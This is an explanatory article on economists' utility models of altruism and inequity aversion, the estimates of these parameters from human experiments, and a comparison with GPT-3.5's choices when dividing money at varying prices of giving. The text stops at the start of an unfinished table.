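# Altruism and inequity-aversion parameters of chat models compared with those of human subjects

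## Utility models of giving and how they are fitted to choices

Social preferences are the concern people show for what others receive. Economists measure them with small games in which a subject divides money with a stranger or decides whether to accept a division that a stranger has proposed. They then look for a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, that gives the highest scores to the outcomes the subject chose. The formula's parameters measure, for example, how heavily the subject weighs another person's payoff or how much the subject dislikes receiving less than the other person.

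Since 2023, researchers have had chat models (language models further trained to answer users as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude) play the same games. They compare the models' fitted parameters with those of human subjects. The comparison depends on a few formulas that economists designed for people, and on the statistical method used to estimate parameters from choices.

### The games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with another player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it, but many people give some away. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews the experiments and reports that donations cluster at nothing and half the sum.

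In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. In the laboratory, responders often reject low offers and many proposers offer half. Proposers may offer half out of kindness or because they fear rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the split, so economists use it to measure generosity alone.

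Researchers infer preferences from choices by assuming that a subject who picks split A when split B was also available ranks A at least as high as B. A single choice, such as giving $2 out of $10, is consistent with many rankings, so they collect several choices per subject, or one choice from many subjects, and look for a formula that accounts for all of them.

### Four utility functions

Write x for the chooser's own payoff and y for the other player's. The simplest formula is a weighted average:

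U = b·x + (1 − b)·y

The payoff weight b is 1 for a purely selfish chooser and 0.5 for one who counts both payoffs equally. A chooser with b below 0.5 gives the other player's payoff more weight than their own. Some economists instead write utility as own payoff plus k times the other's payoff, which ranks the options the same way when b = 1/(1 + k).

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people care about the gap between payoffs:

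U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The chooser loses α (envy) in utility for each dollar they are behind and β (guilt) for each dollar they are ahead, so only one penalty can apply at a time. At β = 0.5, a chooser who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, the chooser would throw a dollar away just to narrow the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible, so they required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A chooser with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so reduces the other player's payoff by at least $1.25. They also assumed that α is at least as large as β, reasoning that being behind hurts more than being ahead.

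Three years later Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, went back to the weighted average but let the weight depend on who is ahead:

U = (1 − ρ)·x + ρ·y when x ≥ y

U = (1 − σ)·x + σ·y when x ≤ y

Here ρ is the weight on the other's payoff when the chooser is ahead, and σ the weight when the chooser is behind. (Their full version has a further term that lowers both weights when the other player has misbehaved.)

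For two players, the Fehr-Schmidt formula is a special case of this one. When the chooser is ahead, x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)·x + β·y, so ρ = β. When the chooser is behind, x − α(y − x) equals (1 + α)·x − α·y, so σ = −α, and envy is a negative weight on the better-off player's payoff. The payoff-weight formula is another special case, in which ρ and σ both equal 1 − b.

Charness and Rabin also allow σ to be positive. In one of their games, subjects chose between 400 units of money for each player and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other player. A Fehr-Schmidt chooser would never take the second option, whatever the values of α and β, because it gives them 25 units less and puts them behind. A Charness-Rabin chooser takes it whenever σ exceeds 25/375, or about 0.07. About half of the subjects chose it.

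All three formulas are built from straight lines, and this has an awkward consequence in the dictator game, as the example below makes plain. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a curved one, the CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution):

U = (a·x^r + (1 − a)·y^r)^(1/r)

The self-weight a is roughly equivalent to b, and the curvature r measures how readily the chooser trades one payoff against the other. At r = 1 the formula is again the weighted average and a equals b; if a is 0.5, the chooser maximises the total payoff. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes x^a·y^(1 − a), and the chooser devotes a fixed share of the budget to each player. As r falls toward minus infinity, only the smaller payoff counts, and the chooser equalises the two. Andreoni and Miller call this curvature ρ, but it is unrelated to Charness and Rabin's ρ.

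### One ten-dollar split

Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide and every dollar given up reaches the other player. The table lists the utility of five splits under each formula, using one set of parameters per formula.

| Formula and parameters | Keep 10 | Keep 8 | Keep 6 | Keep 5 | Keep 2 | Best split of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff weight, b = 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | keep 10 |
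| Fehr-Schmidt, α = 1, β = 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −4.0 | keep 5 |
| Charness-Rabin, ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.1 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | keep 10 |
| CES, a = 0.6, r = 0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | keep 6 |

In the payoff-weight model, a dictator keeps everything if b, the weight on their own payoff, is above 0.5, and gives everything away if b is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all splits. A dictator with a b of 0.6 gives nothing, despite putting substantial weight on the other player's payoff, because they still value a dollar for themselves more. Such a dictator gives only if a gift is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver.

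In the Fehr-Schmidt model, each dollar a dictator gives costs a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two, which is worth 2β. Giving raises the dictator's utility if β is above 0.5, and continues to do so until the split is equal. The linear formula therefore allows only gifts of nothing or half. Fehr and Schmidt admitted that the data refute this, since about 60 percent of dictators in an experiment they cite gave something in between. They proposed letting guilt grow faster than the gap, which makes the formula more complicated.

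Envy (α) doesn't affect this split, since no dictator with a positive α would give more than half. It matters when someone else divides the money. If a proposer offers $2 and keeps $8, the responder's utility is 2 − 6α from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so a responder with α above one third rejects. But α may not be measuring envy here. Charness and Rabin point out that a responder who rejects a mean offer may be retaliating against the proposer. When they let subjects choose between 200 for themselves with 800 for the other player and nothing for either, and no one was to blame for the unequal option, all 36 chose the unequal option. This gives the retaliation reading only limited support, because even when another player had passed up an equal split to offer them this one, only about one in ten rejected it.

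The first four scores in the Charness-Rabin row match those in the payoff-weight row because ρ = 0.4 is equivalent to b = 0.6 when the dictator is ahead. The rows differ only at the last split, where the dictator is behind and the lower weight σ replaces ρ.

Of the four dictators, only the CES dictator gives the other player some money but keeps more. Lowering r to −1 reduces the amount kept from $6 to about $5.50, and raising it to 0.5 increases the amount to about $6.90. But raising the self-weight a would also increase the amount kept, so researchers can't distinguish a high a from a high r using one ordinary dictator split.

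Andreoni and Miller got round this by varying the price of giving. Their subjects divided between 40 and 100 tokens, and a token could be worth a different number of points to each player. If a token is worth three points kept and one point passed, then each point for the other player costs the dictator three. The splits open to the dictator at a given price form a budget set, and for a budget m and price p they satisfy x + p·y = m. Maximising the CES function on such a set gives the share of the budget that the dictator keeps:

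share kept = A / (A + p^(−r/(1 − r))), where A = (a/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − r))

The sign of r determines whether the dictator keeps more or less as the price of giving rises. With a = 0.6 and the same $10 budget, a dictator with r = 0.5 keeps $6.92 when giving the other player a dollar costs $1, $8.18 when it costs $2, and $5.29 when it costs $0.50. This dictator spends more on giving when it is cheap, to raise the total payoff. With r = −1, the dictator keeps $5.51, $4.64 and $6.34 at the same prices, spending more on giving when it is expensive so that the other player doesn't fall too far behind. The amounts the two dictators keep differ by $1.41 at a price of $1 and by $3.54 at a price of $2.

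A person with a self-weight of 0.6 keeps everything under one formula and six dollars in ten under another. Estimates from different studies can be compared only if the studies fitted the same function. Even then, the choice of games can affect the results, as Charness and Rabin warn about their own estimates.

### From choices to parameters

Before fitting a particular formula, it is useful to check whether any utility function could have produced the choices. Suppose a dictator picks split A when B was affordable, and another time picks B when A was affordable with money to spare. No stable ranking in which more money is better could produce both choices. The consistency score, usually called CCEI, measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear, so a score of 1 means there are no significant contradictions.

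A high consistency score means little if random choices would also score high. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) simulated subjects who chose at random. They averaged 0.91 on eight budget sets but 0.60 on fifty. A score of about 0.95 is therefore weak evidence of a stable ranking in a short experiment but good evidence in a long one.

Real choices are never perfectly tidy, so the fitting has to allow for noise. A random-utility model does this by treating the better-scoring option as more likely rather than certain. With two options, Charness and Rabin use the logit form:

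probability of option 1 = exp(γ·U₁) / (exp(γ·U₁) + exp(γ·U₂))

The precision γ measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. At γ = 0, the chooser picks each of the two options with equal probability. At very large γ, the chooser almost always takes the option with higher utility. At values in between, the chooser often takes the lower-utility option when the two utilities are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

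To fit the model, a computer starts with initial values for the parameters. It computes the probability of each observed choice under those values and multiplies the probabilities together to get the likelihood. It then changes the values and repeats the calculation until no other values make the observed choices more likely.

Suppose a chooser decides ten times between keeping all $10 and splitting it evenly, and keeps it all seven times. With γ fixed at 1, the payoff-weight formula scores keeping the money at 10b and splitting it at 5. If b is 0.5, both options are equally likely each time, and the observed sequence has a probability of about 0.0010. If b is 0.8, the chooser should keep the money 95 percent of the time, so three equal splits are unlikely and the probability drops below 0.0001. At b = 0.6 the probability is 0.0022, and it is highest at b = 0.585, which is therefore the best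 fit.

But γ isn't known in advance either, and different pairs of b and γ can produce the same choices. A chooser with b = 0.6 and γ of about 0.85 keeps the money seven times in ten, and so does one with b = 0.55 and γ of about 1.7. The ten choices can't distinguish a mild preference with little noise from a stronger one with more noise. Separating the two requires varying the payoffs. If the options are $10 for self and nothing for the other, or $5 for self and $15 for the other, the first chooser takes the selfish option about 7 percent of the time and the second about 0.1 percent.

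The same fitting method can compare formulas. Charness and Rabin fitted several to 903 choices by their second movers. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the fit is better, was −593.4 for pure self-interest and −574.5 for a single payoff weight. It rose to −527.7 when the weight could differ between being ahead and being behind. Nearly all of that last gain came from ρ, the weight when ahead, since fixing σ, the weight when behind, at zero gave −527.9. A single weight b therefore omits the difference between being ahead and being behind, which mattered a good deal to these subjects.

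Those estimates assume everyone has the same preferences, so real differences between people end up in the noise term. Charness and Rabin call this crude. Andreoni and Miller had eight to eleven choices per subject and pooled similar subjects into groups. Fisman and colleagues had each subject work through fifty budget sets on a screen, enough to fit a separate a and r for each person. Both studies put the noise on the share kept rather than on the utilities, but they search for the best-fitting parameters in the same way.

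### When the chooser is a chat model

Human subjects in these experiments play for money. Andreoni and Miller paid ten cents a point on one decision drawn at random, so any decision could determine the payment. A chat model reads a description of money that nobody will pay. Hypothetical payoffs may change people's answers too. Charness and Rabin also asked students how they would behave in imaginary games, and some of the answers suggested more dislike of unequal payoffs than the paid games did. Comparing a chat model's answers with paid human choices therefore mixes the effect of being a model with the effect of hypothetical payoffs. Human answers to hypothetical games would be a cleaner baseline.

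The own payoff, x, is also harder to interpret for a chat model, which has no obvious use for $8 that a person could spend. The prompt usually has to say whose money it is. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) told GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to act as "a human decision maker" dividing points with a randomly matched subject, so x was the payoff of an imaginary person. A fitted self-weight near one half could come from a disposition to share, indifference to money that has no use, or a good imitation of what a considerate person would write, and the formula cannot distinguish between these explanations.

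In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) treat chat models as implicit computational models of humans, useful for learning about people. They set a model's preferences through the prompt. A model told that it cares only about equity picks the equal option, and one told that it cares only about itself picks the selfish option. A fitted parameter therefore describes a model together with its prompt. Horton and colleagues also worry that models may repeat results memorised from published studies, and the dictator game has been published on extensively.

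Wording is a further problem because all four formulas take only payoffs as input. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game in which about 70 percent of people gave something. When the experimenter added the option of taking a dollar from the other player, the most common choice became giving nothing, though only a fifth of subjects took the dollar. No function of payoffs alone explains why adding an option that most people reject would stop them from giving. Capraro and colleagues also cite experiments in which relabelling the options changed what people chose. A chat model receives the game only as text, so there is good reason to vary the text before trusting a parameter.

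Repeating decisions is easier with a chat model than with a person. Chen and colleagues ran their set of 25 decisions 100 times with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its text, at zero. A model that starts each run afresh has no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can observe the noise in its choices directly, whereas with human subjects they have to infer it. The spread across the 100 runs is variation within one model, so it can't show whether chat models differ from one another as people do.

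Fitting a utility function to choices does not require the chooser to want anything. If the choices are consistent, some utility function could have produced them, so Chen and colleagues write that language models act "as if" they were rational decision makers. They note that researchers have also measured economic rationality in rats and pigeons. A fitted b of 0.6 summarizes a set of choices and can be used to predict further ones, and it can describe a chat model well even if the model has no desire for money or fairness.

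## How social preferences are distributed among people

People differ so much in these games that the human average alone is a poor basis for comparison. If one person keeps everything and another gives everything away, their average is an even split, which neither of them chose. A comparison with chat models therefore also needs the spread of human preferences, which depends on whom the researchers recruited.

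### Giving and its price

Christoph Engel, in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), pooled the results of more than a hundred papers. The average dictator gave about 28 percent of the money, but roughly 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave all of it. A chat model that gives 28 percent every time would therefore match the human mean but behave like few people.

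Andreoni and Miller's experiment, which varied the price of giving, helps explain the peaks. Of their 176 student subjects, 43 percent followed one of three rules exactly: 23 percent kept everything, 14 percent equalised the payoffs, and 6 percent maximised the total by favouring whoever gained more from each token. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest rule, the shares rose to 47 percent selfish, 30 percent equality-seeking and 22 percent efficiency-seeking.

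People who only approximated a rule were much less extreme than the rule's name suggests. The CES function fitted to the approximately selfish has a self-weight a of 0.76 and a curvature r of 0.62, which implies keeping $9.53 of $10 when giving a dollar costs a dollar. For the approximate equality-seekers, a is 0.65 and r is −0.35, which implies keeping $6.16. For the approximate efficiency-seekers, a is 0.58 and r is 0.67, which implies keeping $7.16. The last two groups differ more when giving a dollar costs only 50 cents, with the equality-seekers keeping $6.57 of the $10 and the efficiency-seekers keeping $3.83.

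Fisman and colleagues' method of fifty budget sets per person later reached a broader American public. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and colleagues (2015), in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, compared students at Yale Law School with about a thousand members of the American Life Panel, a standing survey panel of American adults. About half of the panel members had a positive r, meaning that they leaned toward efficiency, and the other half leaned toward equality. Among the law students about four in five leaned toward efficiency. The law students also put more weight on their own payoffs and chose more consistently. (Chen and colleagues' human comparison group for GPT-3.5, 347 Americans, likewise divided money at varying prices.)

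### Envy and guilt

When Fehr and Schmidt proposed their model in 1999, they had no estimates of α and β for individual people, so they chose a distribution of α to match the rejection rates in published ultimatum games. In their model, a responder accepts an offer only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α) of the total. A responder therefore rejects offers below a quarter of the money if α is 0.5, below a third if α is 1, and below four ninths if α is 4. They assumed that 30 percent of people have an α of 0, 30 percent have 0.5, 30 percent have 1 and 10 percent have 4.

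Fehr and Schmidt inferred β, the guilt parameter, from proposers' offers. Suppose a proposer knows that nine in ten responders accept a third of the money and that all of them accept four ninths. A proposer with no guilt (β = 0) does best by offering a third and taking the one-in-ten risk of rejection. One with β = 0.25 does best by offering four ninths, and one with β = 0.6 does best by offering half. Fehr and Schmidt assigned these three values to 30, 30 and 40 percent of people, respectively. But any β below about 0.235 leads to the offer of a third, and any β above 0.5 leads to an equal split, so the offers only place β within wide ranges, from which the three values were chosen for convenience.

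Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 145 direct estimates of α and 144 of β from 40 articles, all based on studies that paid their subjects. They averaged these, giving more weight to the more precise estimates and accounting for similarity among estimates from the same study. The weighted mean is 0.467 for α (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for β (0.266 to 0.396). Someone with these two values rejects ultimatum offers below about 24 percent and, when ahead, pays up to 49 cents to give the other person a dollar.

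These intervals describe uncertainty about the mean and say little about how much people vary. The raw estimates vary a lot, and they vary with the kind of task:

| Estimates | Envy, α | Guilt, β |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, mean | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, all estimates, mean (median) | 0.33 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.26) |
| Strategic games only, mean (median) | 0.63 (0.30) | 0.11 (0.12) |
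| Individual choices only, mean (median) | 0.12 (−0.07) | 0.31 (0.31) |
| All estimates, weighted mean | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In strategic games, such as the ultimatum game, a subject's earnings also depend on what someone else does, while in individual choices, such as the dictator game, the subject alone decides. Average envy is about five times as large in strategic games as in individual choices, where the median estimate is slightly below zero, so the typical subject is mildly kind to people who are better off. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the view that α in strategic games also reflects reciprocity, the urge to retaliate against a mean offer. Charness and Rabin's view that people reject offers in order to retaliate looks better supported here than in their own data. Guilt is larger in individual choices, where the subject alone is responsible for the outcome.

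A chat model's α from an ultimatum game should therefore be compared with the human value of 0.63, and one from a menu of splits with 0.12. Comparing either with the overall human value of 0.47 would create or hide a gap for reasons unrelated to the model.

The meta-analysis has some weaknesses. Nunnari and Pozzi had to approximate the standard errors of 78 of the 289 estimates because the original articles gave no usable ones. They also found a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the threshold of statistical significance. Correcting for selective publication lowers mean α to 0.340 and raises mean β to 0.400, but both stay well above zero. They conclude that there is no compelling evidence of bias.

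### The quarrel over the 1999 numbers

In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the Fehr-Schmidt model as an example of lax standards. They complained that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the distribution of α and β to suit the data, then wrote as if the model had passed a test. Fehr, Schmidt and their co-authors later used a different, simpler distribution for experiments on contracts, and Binmore and Shaked thought this change gave the researchers too much freedom. Some of the model's successes came from competitive markets, where plain selfishness predicts the same outcome.

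Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion: A Reply to Binmore and Shaked* (2010). They said they had meant the 1999 paper to show that one simple model could account for the broad pattern across games, with generosity in some and ruthless competition in others, and had never aimed for exact prediction. They defended the later distribution as a simplification that made the contract models solvable.

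That is a reasonable defence of the 1999 paper. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that economists later used its distribution as a benchmark for counterfactuals and policy recommendations, and the defence is weaker for those uses.

Later estimates support some of the 1999 assumptions. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a mean β of 0.32, which is almost exactly the weighted mean of the published estimates, though the match may be partly luck because ultimatum offers constrain β only loosely. Their mean α is nearly twice the later figure. Their assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt is poorly supported, since α exceeded β in only 57 of the 140 cases in which a study estimated both. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 showed no envy. The correlation between the two parameters is 0.04, so how much a group dislikes being behind does not help predict how much it dislikes being ahead.

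### Types of people

The average α and β of a group may not describe anyone in it. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016) looked for groups of people with similar preferences. They recruited students at two universities in Zurich and gave them 39 dictator games, each a choice between two splits, and 78 similar games in which another player had first done something kind or unkind. The students repeated the games three months later. Of the 174 who attended both sessions, Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 whose choices were too erratic to fit, leaving 160.

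The estimates come from a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a small number of types, each with its own weights on the other player's payoff and its own amount of noise. Fitting the model gives the weights, each type's share of the population, and each student's probability of belonging to each type. Three types gave the cleanest sorting, and almost every student had probabilities close to 0 or 1. The table gives the weights in Charness-Rabin form, with the February estimate first and the May estimate second.

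| Type | Share of students | Weight when behind, σ | Weight when ahead, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40%, 36% | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.46, 0.49 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47%, 54% | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.10 |
| Averse to being behind | 12%, 10% | −0.44, −0.33 | −0.15, −0.05 |

A strong altruist who is ahead pays up to 86 cents to give the other player a dollar, and a moderate altruist pays up to 15 cents. Students of the third type pay to take money away from someone who is better off. Bruhin and colleagues report that these students will pay 78 cents per dollar removed, but this seems to be a sign error, because a weight of −0.437 in their formula implies about 30 cents.

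No selfish type emerged, which is surprising given that Andreoni and Miller put the selfish share at 47 percent. The difference may partly reflect the prices in their experiment, where giving the other player a dollar never cost less than 25 cents. A moderate altruist willing to pay at most 15 cents would have kept everything and been counted as selfish. The measured share of selfish people therefore depends partly on the lowest price of giving in the study. The literature mostly agrees that purely self-interested people are a minority, and Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from their review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of people have some sort of social preference.

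The type averse to being behind is small, and averaging over all the students hides it completely. When Bruhin and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone, the weights were positive both when behind (0.08) and when ahead (0.26). A person with those weights would never pay to hurt anyone, yet up to a fifth of the students did so in some games. The meta-analysis has the same problem. To include one set of estimates from this experiment, Nunnari and Pozzi had to combine the three types into a single α of −0.042, which implies a very slight kindness toward the better-off and doesn't match any of the types.

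The distribution is different in a broader population. In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) studied 1,731 people who broadly matched the French- and German-speaking Swiss population in age, gender and region. Each person made twelve decisions, choosing one of seven splits each time. Giving up money raised the other person's payoff in some decisions and lowered it in others, where envious people could act on their envy.

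Fehr and colleagues then grouped people by their raw choices, without assuming a utility function. They represented each person as a point with twelve coordinates, one per decision. The algorithm begins with everyone in a single group around the average point. Anyone farther than a set distance from the centre of every existing group starts a new one. The algorithm then recalculates the centres and repeats the process until nobody changes group. The researcher chooses the distance, and a shorter one yields more groups. Three groups fit the data much better than one, but adding a fourth barely improved the fit.

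The largest group, 45 to 54 percent depending on the sample, equalised payoffs whether this meant giving money to the other person or destroying the other person's money. A second group of 30 to 42 percent gave to people who were worse off but didn't pay to reduce anyone's payoff. The remaining 10 to 24 percent, the selfish group, mostly maximised their own payoff. These shares were fairly stable over time. Among the 467 people who took part in both 2017 and 2020, the selfish group grew from 10 to 16 percent and the other two shrank slightly.

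In the twelve original decisions, the equal split was always the middle of the seven options, so a bored participant who clicked on the middle every time would have been classified as inequality-averse. The same people also faced decisions with no equal split, where an inequality-averse person should choose the least unequal option, which lies at one end. Fehr and colleagues estimated α and β for each group from the original decisions and used them to predict these new ones. They predicted 67 to 73 percent of the choices exactly, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. Such accuracy would be unlikely if half of the sample had only been clicking on the middle.

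The inequality-averse and altruistic groups both tended to split money evenly when giving helped the other person. Their choices differed only when equality required destroying money. A chat model that splits $10 evenly could therefore belong to either group, and the two groups together make up more than three quarters of the Swiss samples.

### Students, citizens and countries

The two Swiss studies found different types of people to be most common. Inequality-averse people were the largest group in the general population but were absent among the Zurich students, probably in part because the participants differed. Fehr and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the inequality-averse type may not exist among students, and that higher education generally goes with less inequality aversion. Bruhin and colleagues cite a representative Dutch sample in which young and well-educated people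 were less inequality averse than average.

The options differed as well. The Zurich students always chose between two unequal splits, which Bruhin and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden some inequality aversion. These two studies therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the options. The American comparison is cleaner because the Yale law students and the survey panel did the same task, and there too the students cared less about equality. Engel's pooled data show a similar difference in generosity, with non-students giving more than students.

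About three quarters of the human studies that Nunnari and Pozzi collected used only college students, and just four recruited a representative sample, so a chat model that shares more than the typical laboratory subject may be closer to an ordinary person.

Social preferences also vary by country, though few countries are well covered. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis, twenty took place in northern Europe, ten in the United States, six in southern Europe and three in China. Subjects in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey showed more guilt about being ahead than subjects in northern Europe or the United States. Marini and Ulivieri (2024) found that a country's level of individualism predicts prosocial behaviour in experiments, after controlling for economic development and cultural diversity. MobLab, an online platform for economic games, has a much larger and more international pool of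 players. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) analysed 78,657 people from more than 35 countries and found fewer than a dozen clusters of best-fitting profiles among those who had played at least five game roles. These profiles include traits such as risk aversion and strategic sophistication, so the number of clusters is hard to compare with the three types of giver.

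### How well the parameters travel between games

If α and β measure something lasting about a person, estimates from one game should help predict what the same person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, tested this by having the same subjects play four games. They estimated each subject's α from ultimatum responses (mean 1.18) and β from a series of dictator choices (mean 0.47). They then used these estimates to predict each subject's play in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where two players in turn choose whether to cooperate, and in a public-good game, where members of a group decide how much to put into a common pot. The distribution of parameters reproduced the group's overall pattern of play reasonably well, but the model predicted individuals' play much less accurately.

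Bruhin and colleagues found that individual estimates did predict behavior in a new game. In their second session, the students also played ten trust games, in which one player can hand control of a sum to another and hope to get a fair share back. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic variables explained 6 percent of the variation in who returned the money. Adding a prediction based on each student's type raised this to 35 percent, and using the student's own fitted parameters instead of the type's gave 34 percent. These individual estimates may have predicted better than Blanco, Engelmann and Normann's because each was based on 117 choices, which makes them much less noisy.

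The failed predictions followed a pattern. The estimates predicted that students averse to being behind would never return money in the trust games, because they put no positive weight on the other player's payoff. But when returning money cost them little, they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. The estimates also predicted that the altruists would never punish anyone in other games, but they punished players who took an unequal split of 300 and 900 when 600 each was available. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that obvious kindness or unkindness provokes stronger reactions than their estimates allow for.

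Some people also changed type between sessions. Of the students whom the model classed as strong altruists in May, 84 percent had been the same type in February. Of those it classed as averse to being behind in May, 56.5 percent had been the same type in February.

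## GPT-3.5 and a US sample dividing money at varying prices

To estimate both the self-weight a and the curvature r for a chat model, Chen and colleagues varied the price of giving. In 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 and 347 people from a representative US sample the same kind of task, with instructions as similar as possible.

### The task

In each round, the chooser divides 100 points with a randomly matched stranger. Each point is worth M dollars if the chooser keeps it and N dollars if the stranger gets it. M and N both lie between 0.1 and 1, and at least one is 0.5 or higher. The price of giving the stranger a dollar is M/N, which ranges from 10 cents to 10 dollars. If M is 0.8 and N is 0.2, for example, each dollar for the stranger costs the chooser four dollars.

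A run consists of 25 rounds with randomly drawn returns. GPT-3.5 did 100 runs of this task and 100 with each of three other pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, and meat and tomatoes. The other three tasks are unrelated to altruism, but they help a good deal in interpreting the social one.

Each human subject made 100 decisions across all four tasks. They received $6 for taking part, and one in thirty also received a bonus that usually depended on one of their decisions. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each subject to one of three versions of the tasks. One used the wording of the model's main runs, another restated the prices, and the third offered a list of options instead of a free choice of points. The main comparison uses the subjects who saw the first version, of whom there were 115, going by the sample sizes in the appendix.

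### Testing for contradictions

Chen and colleagues first checked whether any utility function could have produced the choices. They relied on Sidney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which states that some well-behaved utility function fits a set of budget choices if and only if the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. The axiom rules out contradictions between two choices and across longer chains of choices. Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that because the theorem holds in both directions, no further test of the same data could show choices that satisfy GARP to be irrational.

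Two choices are enough for a violation. Suppose a point is worth $1 to the chooser and $0.50 to the stranger in round one, and these values are swapped in round two. In round one the chooser keeps 20 points, so the chooser gets $20 and the stranger $40. In round two the chooser keeps 80 points, so the chooser gets $40 and the stranger $20.

At round one's returns, the second split would have cost 80 points, 40 for the chooser's $40 and 40 for the stranger's $20. That would have left 20 points to spare, but the chooser took the first split. At round two's returns, the first split would also have cost 80 points, but the chooser took the second. These choices are inconsistent because the chooser bought more for the stranger when the stranger's dollars were expensive and less when they were cheap.

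If both budgets shrink to 80 points, neither rejected split would leave any points unspent. The contradiction then disappears, so the consistency score for these two choices is 0.8. If the rejected splits had cost 98 points each, the score would have been 0.98, and the contradiction would hardly matter.

In the social task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.997 on average and people scored 0.967. Of the model's 100 runs, 81 contained no contradictions, compared with about half of the human sets. The appendix implies that random choices on these budgets would average about 0.72, so the test could distinguish consistent choices from random ones. GPT-3.5 also did better than people on the three other measures of inconsistency that Chen and colleagues computed.

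The higher score is less impressive than it sounds, because consistently following any simple rule would score 1. Examples include keeping everything, equalising the payoffs, and putting 50 points on each person regardless of the returns. Andrews adds that the experiment had only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that contradictions may be easier to find in richer settings.

A model could score well by clustering its answers, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether it responded to prices. The rank correlation between the relative price of a payoff and the relative amount bought was −0.951 for GPT-3.5 and −0.681 for people. But a model that always put 50 points on each person would also pass this check, because its payoffs would rise and fall with the returns and the correlation would be −1. The fitted curvature is more informative here, because a fixed split of the points corresponds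 to an r of zero.

### Self-weight and curvature

Chen and colleagues estimated a and r by fitting the CES function to the share of the budget that each chooser kept. Because many people keep everything in some rounds, Chen and colleagues used a tobit model, which allows for many shares of exactly zero or one. They excluded anyone with a consistency score below 0.95, which left 281 of the 347 people across the three versions of the social task. The human estimates therefore describe the more consistent four fifths of the sample.

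| Estimate | Self-weight, a | Curvature, r |
|---|---|---|
| People, pooled | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| People, mean of individual fits (standard deviation) | 0.751 (0.203) | −0.557 (3.439) |
| GPT-3.5, pooled | 0.512 | 0.520 |
| GPT-3.5, mean of fits to each run (standard deviation) | 0.513 (0.019) | 0.525 (0.047) |

The pooled figures come from treating all the choices in a group as if one chooser had made them. In these figures, GPT-3.5 puts almost equal weight on its own payoff and the other person's, while people put nearly three times as much weight on their own payoff as on the other person's. GPT-3.5 also favors raising the total payoff more than people do.

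For people, the pooled estimate of r is positive, suggesting a mild leaning toward efficiency, while the average of the individual estimates is negative, suggesting a leaning toward equality. The average is less reliable because r has no lower limit. Someone with an r of −20 behaves almost like someone with an r of −10, since both come close to equalising the payoffs, but the first pulls the average down twice as far. GPT-3.5 has a higher r than people whichever estimate is used.

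The parameters are easier to judge when converted into shares of money kept. At a price of giving p, the share kept is A / (A + p^(−r/(1 − r))). For people, a/(1 − a) is 0.735/0.265, or 2.77. Raising this to the power 1/(1 − r), or 1/0.67, gives an A of 4.58. When giving a dollar costs a dollar, p is 1, so people keep 4.58/5.58 of the money, or 82 percent. For GPT-3.5, a/(1 − a) is 1.05 and A is 1.105, so it keeps 1.105/2.105, or 52 percent, at the same price.

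If giving a dollar costs 50 cents, the second term in the denominator rises from 1 to 1.41 for people and to 2.12 for GPT-3.5, whose higher r makes its choices more sensitive to price. People keep 77 percent and GPT-3.5 keeps 34 percent. The table gives the results for a $10 budget at five prices, using the pooled parameters.

| Cost of giving $1 | People keep | Stranger gets | GPT-3.5 keeps | Stranger gets |
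|---|---|---|---|---|
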